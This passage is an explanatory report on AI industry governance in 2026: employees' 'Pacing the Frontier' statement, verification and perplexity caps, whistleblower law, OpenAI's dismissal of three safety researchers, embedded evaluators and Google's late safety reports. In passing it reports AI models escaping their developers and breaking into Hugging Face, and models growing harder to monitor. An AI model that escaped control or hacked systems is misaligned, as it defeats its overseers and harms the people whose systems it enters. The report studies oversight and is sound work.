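The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the public list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives 1,273 verified signatories on 30 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 three days later. Anyone can look up the named signatories, but the list shows only an employer for the anonymous ones, so readers have to trust the organisers' checks on them.

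The first signatures included 533 from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a slightly later count which, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The Google DeepMind figure is too high because it includes signatories who worked elsewhere in Google. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

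These are small shares compared with the nine in ten OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023, but the signatories were unusually senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company, also signed.

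The signatories didn't all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that the wording was too soft and that the signatories should have asked for an option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with much of Soares's criticism but thought many people would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop". The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders want to be able to slow down, though only weak evidence that they want to do it.

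### Whether anyone was under pressure

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it once it was public. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, and Altman and Pachocki had already called for an international body that could slow frontier development, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports.

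The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic already supported what the statement asked for, so it is hard to see how employees were putting pressure on either company by signing it. A reader replying to Mowshowitz made a similar point, that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, whereas this one was an attempt to change government policy. At these two companies, the statement was closer to joint lobbying by staff and management than to employees pressuring their employer.

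Meta was different because its signatories were publicly disagreeing with their chief executive. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that, on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

The endorsements may also become useful later. If OpenAI refused to join a workable scheme, its staff could quote the company's own words. But OpenAI also signed a letter dated 24 July, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", in which 235 companies defended models that anyone can download. A company could consistently support both letters by publishing older models while pacing its newest ones. However, nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a slowdown by a few companies achieves less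 as published models become more capable.

### Why each company races

A simple game shows why signatories who ran AI companies still asked for outside help. Two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers rate each outcome for a company, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
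| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. The same is true for B, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Kaplan described in February when he defended Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause.

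A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking it. Suppose instead that a government fines a company 2 points if it catches it racing, and that it catches a cheat with probability p. If B slows, A can expect 4 − 2p from racing, which is worse than the 3 it would get from slowing only if

4 − 2p < 3, so p > 1/2

If B races, A expects 1 − 2p from racing and 0 from slowing, so slowing is again better only if p is more than half. A lone racer expects 3.2 if the chance of detection is 40 per cent, so it will cheat, but only 2.8 if the chance is 60 per cent, so it will not.

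A bigger fine would deter cheating even if it were detected less often, but no fine deters a company that is sure it won't be caught, so supporters of the statement emphasize verification. Notebookcheck describes the aim as a slowdown that others can verify rather than one that companies only promise, and experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that bind everyone at the same time.

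Verification is partly an engineering problem. A company might tell inspectors that its chips were answering customers' questions when they were training a new model. MIRI's research, which Mowshowitz cites, found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the company reports enough detail. An inspector could therefore rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the numbers match. This would catch false reports about known computers, but it would not reveal a secret data centre.

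The penalty needed also depends on the size of the prize. If AI that improves itself raised the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 6, a fine of 2 would fail even with certain detection, because the company that cheated would still keep 4. This is a reason to agree on large penalties before the prize grows. The game also assumes that both companies would rather slow together than race together. A chief executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated may prefer to race, and verification wouldn't change his mind.

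### A pledge to stop together

Employees could also try to slow AI without waiting for a government. In May 2026, a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop making models more capable for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at every frontier company promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or stay and work only on safety research. Until the condition was met, a website would keep the names secret and publish only a tally for each unnamed company.

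A researcher who stops work alone faces the same problem as a company that slows down alone. She may lose her job, and her colleagues will carry on without her. The pledge requires her to stop only if many others do, so she risks little by signing if the plan fails. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who voluntarily halted research on "mirror life", synthetic organisms they feared they couldn't control.

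The practical obstacles are serious. The website would have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and the post's author knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. A company could dismiss anyone who walked out, and a researcher on an H-1B visa would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Many employees are also due shares that they will receive only if they stay. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* thought this incentive was so bad that organising laboratory staff no longer seemed very valuable. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October is unlikely to have encouraged others to take the risk.

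The condition may be the biggest problem, because too few willing staff at one company can block the walkout everywhere. The proposed list of companies included xAI and two Chinese ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If N were 50, the first-day signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" would have been enough at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the lack of signatories at xAI would have prevented the walkout. Signing a statement that your employer endorses is much easier than stopping work. A low N would also achieve little, since losing 50 researchers for a few months would hardly affect Google.

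A walkout may have less effect as companies automate more of their research, because they depend less on the employees who might refuse to do it. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

### Objections to the statement

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The usual reply, which follows from the game, is that a company that stops alone loses its position and may not make anyone safer. But OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face incident, so one company can halt briefly on its own. The executives who signed could also have promised to slow down if their rivals did, but they didn't. Sinofsky's objection is weak against the employees, who can't make that promise for their companies, but stronger against Amodei, who could at least have offered it.

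An agreement between rivals to slow down also looks like collusion. Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing to hold back their products, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues. Government involvement could reduce the legal risk, but it wouldn't remove the suspicion that the leading companies want rules to keep out new competitors. The Next Web describes this as a charge rather than a proven motive. The effect on competition would depend on the rule. A cap on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up, while an expensive licence for every developer would protect the leaders.

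Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. This is a reason to have someone outside the industry write and enforce the limits, and the signatories did ask a government for help.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signatories responded by requesting an international effort, and some experts have suggested a deal like nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and inspections. For such a deal to work, Chinese companies that broke it would also have to face a good chance of detection, but American inspectors can't visit a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents,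 a modest step that falls far short of inspections.

### What followed

Two members of Congress quickly used the statement. Ted Lieu linked it to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch. Josh Gottheimer endorsed it on 4 August and went further than the signatories by calling for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He also cited the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which might have led him to call for rules even without the statement.

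The White House finished a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models at about the same time as the statement. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Trump had ordered the framework in June, so the statement can't have prompted it.

On 3 September, five state legislators, the lead sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" together that outsiders could verify. The employees had not asked the companies for this. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for the framework immediately, because the legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The employees probably influenced the statement's use of the phrase "pace the frontier", but the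 legislators cited the recent behavior of AI agents as their reason for the request.

Later that month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments to help govern the pace, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Altman and Musk responded favorably. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others, and by November it had begun working with them.

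That is a real change in conduct, but there is little evidence that the employees' statement caused it. Amodei had signed the statement, and Anthropic had argued for a coordinated pause before the statement appeared. He attributed his new position partly to how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Worry about the pace of AI progress could have produced both the statement and the essay. Perhaps the signatures made it easier for Amodei to act, by showing him that rivals' senior scientists agreed and that his own staff would support him.

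The federal government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

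In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on AI that improves itself and pace frontier AI development more generally. He still rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic was already applying a version of the speed limit to itself. Parekh also reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

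### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that each company show its safeguards are adequate before crossing a limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

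A limit of this kind needs a measure, and Pachocki had just proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (in practice, pieces of words). If it gives the correct words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the passage has two words to predict, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. This means its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a certain value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

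Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who considered it much better than counting computing power, because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

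Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, and the loss figure doesn't reflect what the model gains at this stage.

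In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He compared downloadable reasoning models that had the same perplexity but were released at different times. Their scores on a general capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the frontier normally gained 10 points a year, it would still gain about 5 under the cap. Ivanov doubts that the result fully applies to the leading companies' private models. Under a cap, these companies would also move people and computers to methods it didn't cover, so progress could slow by less than half.

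OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged figures by 4 December, but they hadn't agreed on a limit or on who would check it. Each company measures perplexity on its own models, and a company near the limit would have a reason to choose a favorable test passage or leave out its strongest model. Embedded evaluators could catch this, provided they were free to report it and every major competitor had let them in.

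## Employees alone: warnings, secrecy agreements and dismissals at OpenAI

The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for something most of their chief executives also wanted. An employee who disagrees with her managers about a danger is in a weaker position. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff together were able to defeat its board in November 2023, but the company can replace almost any one of them. A lone employee's main advantage is that she knows things outsiders don't, such as how a model performed in tests before release and which warnings managers rejected.

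An employee can object inside the company, which is the least risky option and lets her keep working on the problem, but her managers may listen and change nothing. She can tell a regulator, which can act only if a law covers the matter. She can speak publicly, which puts more pressure on the company but may get her fired, or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. She can also resign, but then she gives up any shares she hasn't yet earned, and her knowledge of the company's models goes out of date within months.

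Even objecting internally can be risky. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. According to Aschenbrenner, whose account Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing it and then looked for a reason to dismiss him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

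### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause. The clause barred them from ever criticising OpenAI, and they couldn't reveal that the agreement existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he believed this meant giving up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them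 from the non-disparagement terms, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

Publicity almost certainly caused this change, since OpenAI had shown no sign of dropping the terms before the article appeared. The change didn't make any model safer, but it made later warnings possible. It also made silence more informative, because while the terms applied, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing had left happily or was protecting her savings.

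### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They made four requests of AI companies, with mixed success.

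They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to stop using equity to punish critics. OpenAI had largely ended both practices two weeks earlier. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but doesn't require them to connect it to outside experts.

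The signatories also asked for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could discuss risks publicly if they protected trade secrets. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The dispute over the 2026 dismissals is partly about whether the company has such a culture. Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risk after other routes had failed. This request has made the least progress. It is also the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed.

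Platformer complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The lack of detail made the letter less persuasive, but details about an unreleased model or a security failure are usually confidential. The employees could have supplied them only by taking the risk they wanted companies to remove.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects some of these warnings. Europe has a separate system, and a bill in Congress would go further than SB 53.

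| | California's SB 53 | EU law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Reporting tool since November 2025; legal protection since August 2026 | A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 |
| Who qualifies | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
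| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate | The employer or the authorities; the public in some circumstances | Regulators, Congress or the employer |

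SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An employee who reports such a danger needs only reasonable cause to believe that it exists. If she sues over a dismissal and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

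Suppose a tester at Northgate AI, a fictional company, finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Users can easily get around the filter meant to block this help. Northgate releases the model without breaking any law or violating its published safety policy.

SB 53 protects the tester if she tells the attorney general, because assessing this danger is her job and the danger could plausibly kill more than 50 people. But the attorney general may be unable to do much with the report, because the law mainly requires companies to publish safety policies, follow them and report incidents. It doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model, so the model could stay on sale. SB 53 wouldn't protect the tester if she then went to a newspaper. It also wouldn't protect an engineer who trained the model and noticed the same problem, because assessing the risk isn't his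 job. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only for suspected violations of the law.

Northgate may well have broken EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and releasing a model with a filter known to fail could be a breach. EU law also protects someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the danger is imminent. A tester employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use these protections against her American employer.

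The federal bill would cover the engineer as well as the tester, and would protect them if they reported a failure to respond to a serious danger, even if no law had been broken. It would still not protect them if they called a newspaper. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

All three systems suit a sudden danger better than a gradual one. If each new Northgate model were slightly harder to monitor than the last, there might be no single release that created a specific and substantial danger, and the tester would struggle to tell when the law began to protect her. Gradual loss of monitoring was one of the main worries of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

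### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Wang had co-led work on safety cases. Balesni worked on alignment tests and, with other companies, on commitments to preserve monitorability, the ability to oversee a model by reading its written reasoning.

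News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. OpenAI announced that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but didn't say what they were or link the dismissals to METR. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

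Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

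Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting. She asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't act. She said the executive's messages appeared in her inbox without being marked as the executive's, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

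Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that the article had made their work harder because they were trying to get rival companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor.

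The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Both accept that Korbak communicated closely with METR, that Wang opened the email, and that Balesni shared material outside the company. They disagree about whether this broke a clear rule and whether the stated reasons were the real ones. The written policies and dated messages could help settle the first point. Settling the second would require evidence of how OpenAI treated other staff who did similar things and what the managers who made the decision told one another.

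Both sides also have reasons to present the facts selectively. The researchers are defending their reputations. OpenAI may have to protect confidential information and prepare for a lawsuit, but its silence prevents anyone from checking its claims.

SB 53 might not help the researchers even if everything they wrote is true. METR is a private organisation, so talking to it is not the same as reporting to a government authority. A report to a manager could still help them, but they would have to show that it concerned a danger the law covers and that it contributed to their dismissal.

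Their letter made three recommendations. OpenAI should keep its promise to put outside safety auditors inside the company. It should preserve monitorability, and neither OpenAI nor its competitors should go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI should also reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules for working with outside organisations. The last recommendation would be useful whichever side is right, because clear rules would protect both confidential information and employees.

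At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue OpenAI's model pause until there was independent oversight, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### Access for outside evaluators

Altman promised outside auditors on 12 September, just after Anthropic had made a similar commitment, and said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI announced that outside groups could test models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

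OpenAI named the groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI systems, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

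Transluce published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will be able to read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

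Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This restriction matters especially because one of the models that hacked Hugging Face over the summer was an internal prototype. If Transluce found a similar danger in another prototype, it could tell the safety committee but not the public.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators have very narrow access and that none can read the staff's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce already plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

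Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. Outsiders have more access than before, and the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR has not come true. But a few weeks or months of selected access is much less than an employee has, and OpenAI can decline to renew it.

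### Warning the public and weakening the company

Departures of safety staff can alert the public to a problem and also remove people who might have fixed it, and in 2024 they probably did both at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had led the company's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded his team. Around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August, according to Fortune (2024).

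The number of departures is a poor measure of danger, because people also leave because of money or exhaustion, or to start companies. Kokotajlo suspected that many of his colleagues shared his belief that OpenAI wasn't ready for the AI it was close to building, but he told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for all of them. An explanation from the person leaving is better evidence, especially if others can check what it describes.

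The public response also depends on timing. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", as 10News reported. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining rather than in a safety team, left Anthropic with a letter warning that people could lose control of AI. It drew more than 100 million views within days, and three senators with very different views on AI joined the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Coxon testified before New York City Council the next month. Sharma's letter had attracted attention but led to no comparable rush in Congress. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed lawmakers weeks before Coxon's letter, so the letter probably gave them a reason to act on a worry they already had.

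A departure weakens a company more when the person had more influence there. A researcher whose managers ignore her may achieve more outside, and one who joins another developer, as Leike joined Anthropic, can continue the work there. Korbak, Wang and Balesni seem to have had real influence. Korbak helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and find out why its Astra models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI can hire other researchers, but they will need time to learn its systems and earn the trust of outside evaluators.

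The effect on the people who remain could be larger. If they now avoid raising doubts, managers will hear about fewer problems, and the company may look calmer from outside as it becomes less safe. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, while OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking out. Embedded evaluators could learn more by interviewing staff in private, but Apollo's agreement makes that difficult. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

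## Reputation: safety promises, public scorecards and protest

Outsiders can check an AI company's conduct against its public promises without seeing its internal records. If the company breaks a promise, campaigners can tell journalists, customers and possible recruits, hoping the embarrassment will hurt the company more than keeping the promise would have. The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good test of this kind of pressure because the promises, the lapse and much of Google's later conduct are public.

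### Google's promises and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google promised three times to publish information about the safety of its models. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to report on every major public release more powerful than existing models, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It accepted a similar code from the G7 countries that October, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) recount in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

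Google made the third promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when it signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in the assessment. They could hold back details if sharing them would increase risk or give away too much commercial information. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds in their own safety policies.

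Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and within days it opened the model to all its free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental" and a report would come with the full launch. Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, on 16 April. The card didn't mention outside testers. TIME reports that on 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

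Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, and nobody has shown otherwise. The lapse was that outsiders couldn't see the detailed results for 34 days, though hundreds of millions of people could use the model. Some of those results were important. Google DeepMind disclosed in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, an early warning set below the level at which Google thinks a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

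PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, took up the case. It planned a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office for 30 June and expected more than 100 people, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Its members also emailed their MPs. On 29 August it published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

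Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had earlier declined to tell reporters who the testers were, but it now told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Google had given the institute access only after the public release, too late for its tests to influence the decision to release, so Google's answer partly supported the lawmakers' complaint.

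Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release and decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published nothing about its safety when the lawmakers wrote. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

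### What Google did next

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025 with a detailed safety report. The Stack linked to the report in its article on launch day. Google still called the model a preview, but it no longer used that kind of label as a reason to delay the report. However, the report does not name the "third party external testers" who tested the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

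The improvement only partly lasted. In February 2026 Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system with no safety results. Google argued that its framework didn't require new results, but said it had run extra tests and would share them. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, gave only a brief summary of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

The letter may have helped bring about the fuller report in November, but so may new laws. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and Google signed the accompanying code of practice, which requires developers to report their risk assessments to regulators. California passed SB 53 in September, and since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The only result that clearly came from the campaign is a smaller one, which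 is that Google named its testers in reply to a journalist asking about the letter.

### Scoring the White House promises

Researchers have also tried to measure how well companies keep their promises in general, since one broken promise may be an accident. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and co-authors scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into specific criteria and gave credit only for conduct that companies had publicly disclosed.

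OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged

16 × 17 / 5 = about 54 per cent

A company that scored zero may have had excellent security for its weights and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Wang and her co-authors recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. Campaigners in the egg industry already publish the share of pledges that food companies have fulfilled, but they can ask a supermarket for purchasing figures, which are much easier to define than good security.

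A score for keeping promises also depends on what was promised. A company that promises little can easily get full marks, while one that makes a strict promise and mostly keeps it will lose marks.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) avoids this problem by grading companies against absolute standards. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. When the first edition came out in 2024, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody", as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The summary of the latest edition, from July 2026, is more direct about "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

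The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using company documents, research, news reports, scores on safety benchmarks and a survey of 35 questions. They arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities
- current harms, including benchmark scores and past incidents
- safety frameworks, the companies' written policies for managing severe risks
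- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing

Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

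| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
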